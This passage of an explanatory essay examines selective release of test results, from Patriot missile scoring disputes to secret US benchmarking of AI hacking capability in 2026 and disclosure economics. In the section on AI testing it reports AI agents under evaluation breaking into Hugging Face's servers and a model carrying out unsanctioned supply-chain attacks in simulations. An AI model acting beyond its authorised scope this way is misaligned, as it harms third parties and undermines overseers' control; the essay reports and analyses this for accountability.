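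This argument is reasonable for Israel, where the damage was easier to see. Peter Zimmerman, a defence analyst who had cooperated with Raytheon, accepted it for Israel but not for Saudi Arabia, where the damage survey was incomplete. But it cannot show that Patriot was the cause, because the House committee found that some Scuds that nobody had fired at also broke up and landed as duds. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two others.

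### Theodore Postol's videotapes

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for evidence outside the Army's files. Television crews had filmed many of the engagements, and in their footage from Saudi Arabia he counted about 25 interceptors that clearly missed and one that hit something.

Postol (1992), in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, calculated how likely that result would be if the Army's 80 percent rate were true. The batteries had fired about three interceptors at each Scud. If at least one of the three hits 80 percent of the time, each interceptor must hit about 41.5 percent of the time:

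1 − (1 − 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 0.415

The chance of seeing one hit and 25 misses is then:

26 × 0.415 × 0.585²⁵ ≈ 1 in 61,000

If the true rate were 40 percent, the odds against that result would be only about 17 to 1. The tapes were therefore strong evidence against the Army's original claim for Saudi Arabia, but much weaker evidence against a modest success rate.

The calculation assumes that the filmed interceptors were a random sample and that their results were independent. The second assumption is doubtful, because the 26 interceptors came from only ten to twelve engagements. If a battery mistook debris for a warhead, all its interceptors could miss for the same reason.

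It also assumes that Postol read the tapes correctly. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) cites experts who said he could not have done so reliably. News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, whereas the Army's test-range cameras recorded 120 to 250, and the two missiles could shift by up to 70 metres relative to each other between images. A single camera also cannot measure the distance between them. Postol replied that the median miss was 600 metres, far too large to blame on the cameras. GAO did no technical analysis of the videos itself, so its letter does not refute him. Within ten days, though, GAO had found that neither the Army's evidence of success nor Postol's evidence of failure was conclusive.

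By then the Pentagon had also investigated Postol. He held a security clearance as a government consultant and had attended two classified briefings at Raytheon. After he criticised Patriot in the journal *International Security*, Raytheon officials argued that he had used secret material. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him*, an investigator visited him in March 1992, told him the article was "considered" classified, and warned that he could lose his clearance if he discussed it publicly.

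Postol insisted that he had used only videotapes and newspapers, and he testified anyway. The Pentagon dropped the case a week after the committee's chairman, John Conyers, questioned officials about it. The Pentagon could not determine whether the article was based on classified information or on Postol's knowledge of physics. An Army spokesman denied any attempt at intimidation.

The Pentagon had some reason to check an article by a consultant with a clearance. But the Army had announced a success rate while keeping the supporting analysis secret, and a critic with a clearance risked losing it by disputing the rate. Eight years later Postol had a similar dispute over missile defence. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) records his complaint that three investigators had come to his office unannounced after officials moved to classify a letter he had written.

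### The summary of January 2005

American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003. On March 22 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On April 2 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

From August 2003 to June 2004, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the defence secretary, studied Patriot's performance. Its full report is classified. The public summary (Defense Science Board, 2005) has only about three pages of text.

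Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. The Board could "conservatively" declare eight of the engagements successes because other sensors had observed them well enough, and it judged the ninth a "probable success". A month earlier, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) had claimed nine successes out of nine. The Board's "probable" is the kind of category that Hildreth recommended in 1992.

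The Board then described three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, known as Mode IV, had "performed very poorly". Many training exercises had already exposed the problem, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.
- Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war with 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles to engage.

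The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### What the Board left out

The summary does not explain why the software mistook aircraft for missiles. Eight months earlier, the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) had explained one of the two losses in much more detail. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just Iraq's, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base.

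The British investigators also concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had failed without warning its crew. The Patriot battery lacked a second set of identification codes that might have revealed the mistake, and its main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft. The British investigators said the crew had about a minute to respond, but the Army Research Laboratory later said it had less than ten seconds.

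According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's equipment. The British listed that failure as one of eight contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot or its crew.

The Board also omitted an important warning about the classification software. Its summary disclosed the identification equipment's history of failure but not the software's. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory review of how the Army had designed the system around its users, reported that a series of operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying targets. Developers had not fully corrected this, and operators' training did not cover it. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* (Boese) found that Patriot had also engaged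 friendly aircraft in exercises in 2000 and 2002.

Crews had other reasons to doubt what they saw. The AI Incident Database quotes a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery in 2003 and described operators seeing false missiles on their screens. The Board did not mention the false missiles or say how many interceptors the batteries had fired.

### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in 2003. Nine were of Iraqi missiles and two, or 18 percent, were of friendly aircraft, a rate the laboratory called unacceptable. The Board compared the same two losses with 41,000 coalition flights, a rate of one in 20,500. It added that the batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill someone.

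Both calculations are correct. Eighteen percent of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, so its precision, in the terms used for the target-recognition aid, was 82 percent. One in 20,500 coalition flights ended with Patriot shooting the aircraft down. An officer deciding whether to let the system fire automatically needs the first figure, while an air commander estimating total losses needs the second.

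| Question | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many engagements were of friendly aircraft? | 2 of 11 | 18% | 2% to 52% |
| How many coalition flights did Patriot shoot down? | 2 of 41,000 | 0.005% | 0.0006% to 0.018% |
| How many engaged missiles did Patriot destroy, by the Army's count? | 9 of 9 | 100% | 66% to 100% |
| How many were firm successes, by the Board's count? | 8 of 9 | 89% | 52% to 99.7% |

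These are exact binomial intervals, but the true uncertainty is probably wider because the events, like the aid's smoke trials, were not independent. In the F/A-18 case, The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and that each one's report made the others more confident.

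Like the aid's precision, the 18 percent depends on the mix of targets. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles and the same two aircraft, the share would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 percent. The rate per flight has a different weakness, because most of the flights it counts never resembled an attack on a Patriot battery. Suppose only 200 flights by aircraft without working identification equipment descended towards a battery. The loss of the Tornado alone would then give a rate of one in 200, about 100 times the rate for all flights. The Board gave no count of such flights, although it would have been the most useful one to a pilot.

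Patriot's success rate also depends on which missiles are counted. The Board counted only missiles that threatened "areas designated for Patriot defense". Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, quoted in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), started instead from the 23 Iraqi launches in an Army report. She subtracted the nine interceptions, one missile that blew itself up and four that were out of range, which left nine that she thought Patriot should have intercepted but did not. On her count, Patriot stopped nine of 18, or 50 percent, with an interval from 26 to 74 percent.

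Samson's count may understate Patriot's performance. Central Command told Boese that batteries deliberately did not fire at six missiles because of where they were going to land. Not firing at a missile headed for empty desert is not a failure. But a rate based only on engagements also excludes real failures. CSBA's *The Cruise Missile Challenge* reports that Patriot batteries failed to detect or intercept any of the five cruise missiles Iraq fired at Kuwait in 2003, one of which nearly hit a Marine headquarters.

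The engagement rate omits the worst failure of 1991 for the same reason. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that a software error had grown while a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, ran continuously for more than 100 hours. The system looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong place and never engaged it. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

Officials still report how many intercepts succeeded without reporting how many were attempted. In August 2026 General John Rafferty told a conference that an Army command had "successfully engaged 125 ballistic missiles" in the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles And Drones In Epic Fury*. Nobody can calculate a success rate from that number without knowing how many missiles the command tried to stop and how many it should have tried to stop.

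### Why the second account was franker

The failures of 2003 could not be hidden, because three airmen were dead, their families wanted answers, and Britain had published its own findings. In 1991 a miss could look like a hit, because the interceptor exploded in the sky either way. The Dhahran disaster supports this explanation, since its victims were as visible as those of 2003 and GAO published the cause within about a year of the war.

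Different people also did the scoring. In 1992 the Army relied on nine officials from the Patriot project office and related offices, and on staff from Raytheon, which it had paid $520,000 for analysis. The Board's task force had no members from Raytheon. An official from the Army's missile-defence office advised the task force and gave several of its briefings, so it was not fully independent, but its members had less to lose from an unfavourable finding.

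They also had more time and better evidence, because other sensors had recorded most of the engagements. Wartime claims were unreliable in 2003 too. On March 24 a spokesperson said that every Patriot interceptor fired so far had been the new PAC-3 model, but Boese later learned that PAC-3s had destroyed only two of the nine missiles. The drawback of waiting was that the public did not read the Board's findings until almost two years after the aircraft were lost.

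Secrecy may also have been less of an obstacle. An enemy gains little from learning that Patriot sometimes fires on its own side, but could exploit a weakness against cruise missiles. The Board disclosed the friendly fire problem and did not mention such a weakness, though that may only be because it focused on ballistic missiles and friendly fire. Its members also had a reason to publicise the faults they described, since they wanted the Pentagon to fix them.

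Publication did not lead to quick fixes. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems from 2003. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The request to release the software to troops mostly left out the problems with operators and training.

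## Secret government testing of AI models since June 2026

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered secret tests of how well AI models can break into computers. The government has published no summary of the results and has withheld the rules under which companies submit their models. The Patriot summaries left out a great deal, but critics could at least check what they included.

### What the order requires

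On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. The director of the NSA, a Pentagon intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

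The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for companies. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is building would be covered, and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. Trump specified that this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

The order does not require a public summary of any test. It also states that it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court against the government.

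The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, had also been publishing reports on the models it reviewed. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause those reports while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reports had little legal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the department's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

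### A hacking score is not a reliability rate

The secret benchmark measures capability, which is what a model can do at its best. It does not measure reliability, and a highly capable model can still be unreliable.

Suppose that a model breaks into a certain kind of network once in every ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying, with each attempt independent of the others, will probably succeed within 20:

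1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The NSA would have good reason to worry about that model, but a commander who needed it to work on the first attempt would see it fail nine times out of ten. The score would not measure whether the model stays within its orders or how often it attacks the wrong network. The hypothetical target-recognition aid would fall far below any hacking threshold whether it mislabelled five civilian vehicles in smoke or all thirty.

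The "covered" label may not consistently reflect a model's capability. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework applies only to closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. An open model could therefore be better at hacking than a covered one and never get the label.

### How the framework stayed secret

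On August 3 a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. Many observers expected to read it because the order classified the benchmarking but not the framework. The official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to the public merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through the text with invited companies. Axios reported that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

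Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms they accepted and the legal authority for the programme. It expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. The public might not see any test results even if the group won everything it asked for.

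The first documents arrived from the White House science office in mid-September: 132 pages, almost all of them redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first page showed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussion.

The two sides reached an agreement that month, but on October 30 the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter and its index of withheld records. The agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and released none.

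| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, from May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. For Exemption 3, the government relied on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats.

The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because it protects classified information, and the White House official had described the framework as unclassified in August. Part of the text may have been classified all along, or an official may have classified it later, which Obama's order permits even after a request arrives. The letter's warning of "grave damage to national security" matches neither the "serious" damage that makes information Secret nor the "exceptionally grave" damage that makes it Top Secret,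 though this may only be loose drafting.

The government also said it could not separate out and release any part of the 60 pages. That is hard to believe in the case of the framework, since Trump had already published an outline of it in the order. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6, and the public record does not appear to show one since.

### The arguments for and against secrecy

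The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, so most of the official reasoning has to be inferred from the order and the October letter.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark's tasks. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Published tasks would also lose their value as a test, because developers could train on them, deliberately or not. The Pentagon's testers withhold a set of data from developers for the same reason.

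There is also a reasonable case for hiding the trusted partners' names. The government told Protect Democracy that it had drawn the names from confidential customer lists. Hackers could also use a published list to find organisations with early access to a powerful model and try to steal it from them.

Neither argument covers the framework's procedures, such as how a company applies for review or how officials choose partners. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that excluded companies cannot find out why. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the secrecy was "baffling". Some in the industry told Semafor that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. That would leave the government with fewer models to test.

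Critics also doubt that the programme is voluntary. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, this led to the suspension of public access worldwide within ninety minutes, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. After this, companies may not feel free to decline a review. If the reviews affect who may use a model, outsiders have a stronger claim to know how they work.

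Hickok also objects that the order has no role for GAO, no unclassified report to Congress and no access through FOIA. The missing report is a real gap, but the other two objections go too far, because GAO's audits and FOIA rest on laws that a president cannot repeal by leaving them out of an order. Still, a FOIA request may produce only blank pages, as Protect Democracy's experience shows.

Secrecy also affects AI evaluators outside government. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and independent evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that those evaluators cannot tell whether the government's review covers this kind of failure.

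### What Britain published about GPT-6.2 Astra

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published much of the kind of information that the American benchmark keeps secret. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models performed against Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted weakness for the models to find.

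Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the main figures:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |

The institute disclosed that it had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13, with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. It also said that the security firm SpecterOps had helped build the test network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the result is limited because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start.

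These details let a reader judge how much the result proves. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 74 to 100 percent. The runs are ample evidence that the model can break into such a network, but only weak evidence that it would do so nearly every time. The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs, which is fair if a computer crashed but misleading if the model caused the run to fail.

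Switching off the safeguards was also right for a capability test, because a thief or a determined user might get around them. To measure reliability, the institute would have had to test the version people use, with its safeguards on.

### Why this much was safe to publish

Because a simulated network has no real customers, the institute can describe the network's defences without making any company or army easier to attack. An exact account of the models' methods could still help someone attack similar software elsewhere.

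The main finding, that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at hacking, also concerned a strength of the model, so it would not help an enemy make the model fail. A report that an air-defence system misses drones at night, by contrast, would tell an enemy when to attack. In any case, OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched it in November.

Publication also had a clear benefit, because the National Cyber Security Centre used the result to urge organisations to reassess their defences. Thousands of companies may need that warning, and few of their staff hold the security clearances required to read a classified version.

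American officials could publish the same kind of figures without releasing the secret tasks. A sentence such as "the model solved 31 of 40 tasks, at a median cost of $200" would not show which tasks the NSA had chosen. The argument for hiding the exact threshold is stronger, since a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. But the order already allows officials to share assessments with developers, who have the most to gain from making that adjustment.

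The British approach is harder to apply to a weapon. The institute could publish its score because the score did not show how to defeat any system in service. The army could publish how many trials it ran on the target-recognition aid, but not the details about the striped tarpaulins.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked in October whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A month later Britain had OpenAI's unreleased model for its test, so the framework evidently did not prevent sharing in that case.

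### Published tests of how models behave

The AI Security Institute tests behaviour as well as capability. On September 28 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that the real target depends on. This is closer to a reliability finding, because it concerns what a model does without permission. The institute has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during its own cyber testing.

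OpenAI gives a more favourable account of the same model, reporting that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be true, because the tests differed and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one situation. Because both findings are public, readers at least know to ask about that situation.

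### Models on the Pentagon's classified networks

The Pentagon already uses commercial frontier models on classified systems. It has been replacing Anthropic's models since the company insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying in September that about 90 percent of the work had moved. The Maven Smart System, through which Central Command had used Claude in an operation, had switched months earlier.

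Michael told reporters that troops who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT on Maven "liked it a lot better than Anthropic", and had found xAI's Grok "way faster". Both remarks may be accurate, but a model that troops like or find fast could still misread a report about a target. The remarks are not test results, and they do not include what tasks the troops tried, how often the models were wrong or what happened when they were.

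Other officials gave Vincent their impressions of GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work. One official requires staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another warned the department not to "oversell where we are in the AI journey". These comments concern office productivity, so they are even less useful for judging a model that supports military operations.

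Public tests of the commercial products are better evidence, but they may not apply to the versions the military uses. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as tuned for government use, and a model on Maven also works with military data and software that outside testers do not have. The British institute's results for GPT-6 Astra are therefore a reason to ask how OpenAI's models behave on Maven, but they are not enough to establish it.

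Replacing one company's model with another's also makes earlier tests obsolete. In the invented evaluation, the army had tested version 3.1 of an aid, but units were using version 3.4. On Maven the whole model has changed, so any results the Pentagon collected for Claude show little about ChatGPT or Grok. Michael has a good reason to want several suppliers, since the lead can pass from one company to another within a month or even a week, but the testers then have several times as much work.

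The Pentagon's manual on testing AI does not yet cover generative models. In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models that federal, state and local governments use, but Trump's June order did not include that requirement.

Three days after that order, he issued a separate memorandum on AI for national security, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system designed to be reliable may still be unreliable in practice, and the research service does not mention any duty to publish evidence of how reliable these systems are.

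Outsiders have struggled to learn even how the Pentagon uses generative AI. In September The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, sued over the Pentagon's refusal to disclose how senior officials use it, according to the Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

### What the bills in Congress might change

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI. Trahan told Nolan (2026) that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would have fewer reasons to classify its work, but it might still not publish it. CAISI is a civilian agency, and it reportedly stopped issuing reports on White House orders.

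Two other proposals would increase the government's access to models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Officials could use either power while keeping every result secret. It is unclear whether any of the three proposals, or the current defence authorisation bill, would require a public summary of a classified test.

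Some other bills deal more directly with disclosure. Tech Policy Press reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also a discussion draft, includes transparency requirements and independent audits. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees when it received a report of a serious incident, though the public would not necessarily be informed.

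The law on the Pentagon's weapons testers requires an annual report that is unclassified and has no limits on circulation. Congress could ask for the same from the NSA and require each report to state the number of attempts and successes, the version tested and whether its safeguards were on. A general promise of transparency would leave officials to decide what to release.

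## Why a favourable summary can mislead, and what could make it checkable

An army can mislead the public without saying anything false if it publishes favourable findings and withholds unfavourable ones, a practice called selective release. It can release summaries only of the tests that went well, or pick the most flattering facts from a test that went badly. The 2002 white paper on Iraq similarly kept the judgments and left out the caveats.

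Economists have modelled the same behaviour in companies, where managers know more than investors. The models show what an outsider can infer from silence and how much a favourable summary should change their mind.

### What silence reveals

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, hiding bad news does not work. Suppose that an army's aid labels 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 percent of vehicles correctly, that outsiders think the five scores equally likely, and that the army wants outsiders to think as well of the aid as possible. If the army never published scores, outsiders would assume the average, 80. An army with a score of 90 or 100 therefore gains by publishing. Once outsiders realise this, they take silence to mean 60, 70 or 80, which averages 70, so an army with a score of 80 publishes too. That leaves 60 and 70, which average 65, so an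 army with a score of 70 also publishes. Only an army with a score of 60 stays silent, and outsiders can infer its score from its silence.

This result, called unravelling, holds only if the army cannot lie, publishing has no downside for it, and outsiders know the army has a score. The last two conditions often fail for secret weapons tests.

Publishing a weapon's score can help an enemy. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that the unravelling stops early when disclosure harms whoever discloses. If publishing hurts an army as much as losing 12 points would, an army with a score of 90 still publishes, because the resulting 78 is better than the 70 (the average of 60, 70 and 80) that outsiders assume about a silent army. An army with a score of 80 would end up with 68 by publishing, so it stays silent, and silence no longer identifies the worst systems.

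Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts even when revealing them would not harm the company. His explanation was that investors may not know whether the manager has the information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. Managers disclose only part of what they know because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has no information or has bad news.

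A citizen often has the same difficulty with a military AI system, because the test itself may be secret. Let *q* be the chance that a test took place. Assume that a test always separates reliable systems from unreliable ones, that the army publishes every good result and no bad one, and that the citizen starts with even odds. An unreliable system then always produces silence, whereas a reliable one does so only if nobody tested it, which has probability 1 − *q*. After hearing nothing, the citizen should put the chance that the system is unreliable at:

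0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q)) = 0.5 / (1 − q/2)

| Chance that a test took place | Chance that the system is unreliable, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% |

At 100 percent the formula reproduces Grossman and Milgrom's result. At 20 percent, silence is almost worthless as a warning.

Armies also withhold good results for security reasons. If an army publishes only a fraction *g* of its good results, *q* in the formula becomes *q* × *g*. A citizen who is certain that a test took place but knows that the army publishes only a fifth of its good results should again settle on 56 percent. An army that habitually withholds results can therefore hide an unreliable system even when everyone knows it was tested.

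An enemy can draw the same inferences from silence as a citizen can, and an official could reply that habitual secrecy is meant to prevent this. But an enemy who infers that an aid is unreliable still doesn't know whether smoke, darkness or a striped tarpaulin would make it fail.

### What a favourable summary is worth

Now suppose that the army does publish a summary, and that it is favourable. Its value as evidence depends on how often an unreliable system would have received one too. Assume that reliable systems always get a favourable summary and that unreliable ones get one a fraction *b* of the time. At even prior odds, the chance that the system is reliable becomes:

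0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × b) = 1 / (1 + b)

Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of being reliable, and reliable systems always get a favourable summary. If unreliable systems get one 60 percent of the time, reading a favourable summary raises the chance that the system is reliable to only 62.5 percent. If they get one 10 percent of the time, an identically worded summary raises it to 91 percent.

Even odds are a fair starting point for American weapons, since the Pentagon's testers found about half of the systems they rated over nine years to be operationally effective. A more sceptical reader, who starts with a 20 percent chance that the system is reliable, would reach only 29 percent in the first case and 71 percent in the second.

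An unreliable system could get a favourable summary about 60 percent of the time without any dishonesty. Suppose the writer can choose among four measures, such as overall accuracy, accuracy in clear weather, hours of operation and users' opinions. If an unreliable system has a one-in-five chance of looking good on each measure, independently of the others, it will look good on at least one of them 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and the writer can report the best result.

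### Registers, templates and deadlines

A public register of tests would deal with the uncertainty Dye described. The army would enter each test before it began, recording the date, the kind of system and the planned number of trials. It could list a sensitive programme under a code number.

Advance registration also prevents an army from repeating a test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose an aid mislabels 8 percent of vehicles on average, and passes a 60-trial test if it makes two errors or fewer. It has a 13 percent chance of passing a single test. If the army runs ten such tests and publishes only the best result, there is a 76 percent chance that the published result is a pass.

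A register must be complete to be useful. In the restricted 2021 edition of the weapons testers' annual report, the public text did not mark gaps for at least 36 programmes. Readers who trusted its notes would have thought those entries were complete. A register also needs to be combined with a duty to publish, because it can't by itself stop an army from withholding most of its good results.

If a reporting template is fixed before the trials, the writer cannot choose which measure to report. In the example with four measures, this cuts an unreliable system's chance of a favourable summary from 59 percent to 20 percent, and raises a reader's confidence that a system with a favourable summary is reliable from 63 percent to 83 percent. For the invented target-recognition aid, a template with a row for each set of conditions would have had a place for the nine errors in smoke. An official could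 still leave that row blank, but readers would see the omission. An army that already suspected a problem in smoke could hide it by defining a single row for "all weather", so somebody outside the programme should approve the template.

With a deadline, publishing nothing would break the rules. Within, say, 90 days of a test, the army would have to publish either the completed template or a notice that it was withholding the template, with the name of the official who decided. The rule would still depend on enforcement. Congress requires the Pentagon's weapons testers to produce an unclassified annual report, yet the Pentagon removed the links to 26 years of these reports.

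### Signatures, dissents and outside assessors

The evaluators could sign a public statement that the summary fairly represents the secret report. This takes little effort, reveals no secrets, and relies on the only people who know both texts. If evaluators refused to sign five out of six misleading summaries, and the army published nothing without a signature, the 60 percent in the earlier example would fall to 10 percent, and a reader's confidence in a favourable summary would rise from 62.5 to 91 percent.

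Testers who work for the army that wants the summary would probably not refuse to sign so often. A signature still attaches a name to the claim. Members of Congress with clearances can compare the summary with the classified report immediately, and everyone else can do so when the report is declassified. The evaluator should also be free to publish a refusal, because otherwise the army could ask someone else to sign.

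Published dissents give readers similar information without requiring the testers to agree. This example again assumes that 60 percent of unreliable systems get a favourable summary. It also assumes that at least one tester objects to 70 percent of those summaries, and to 10 percent of the summaries of reliable systems. A summary with no dissent then raises a reader's confidence that the system is reliable to 83 percent, and a summary with a dissent lowers it to 19 percent. This remedy depends on protecting the testers' jobs, because if fear of reprisal silences nine out of ten objectors, a summary without a dissent raises confidence to only 64 percent, barely more than a summary from an army that never publishes dissents.

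In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu recommends outside assessors as the remedy. Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the head of the National Security Agency both help set the secret standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside able to catch errors.

Under the proposal, the Pentagon would name federally funded research centres as assessors. These private or university organisations work for the government under long-term agreements. Liu suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure facilities and Pentagon contracts, which limits the extra cost. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would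 assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

The proposal suits commercial models better than weapons. The centres are well protected against influence from developers, which is the worry with a commercial model. But the army that bought a weapon also has an interest in a good result, and the centres depend on Pentagon funding. They would be more independent than the army's own testers, but the public would benefit only if the centres could publish their own view when they disagreed with the agencies. The centres would also have to keep up with AI systems, which Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

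### The drone-strike totals of 2016

Outsiders can sometimes test a government's figure against one of their own. On July 1, 2016, the American government published its count of the people it had killed in strikes, many of them secret, outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The three-page ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covers January 20, 2009 to December 31, 2015:

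| | Official count | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 473 | |
| Combatants killed | 2,372 to 2,581 | |
| Non-combatants killed | 64 to 116 | More than 200 to slightly more than 900 |

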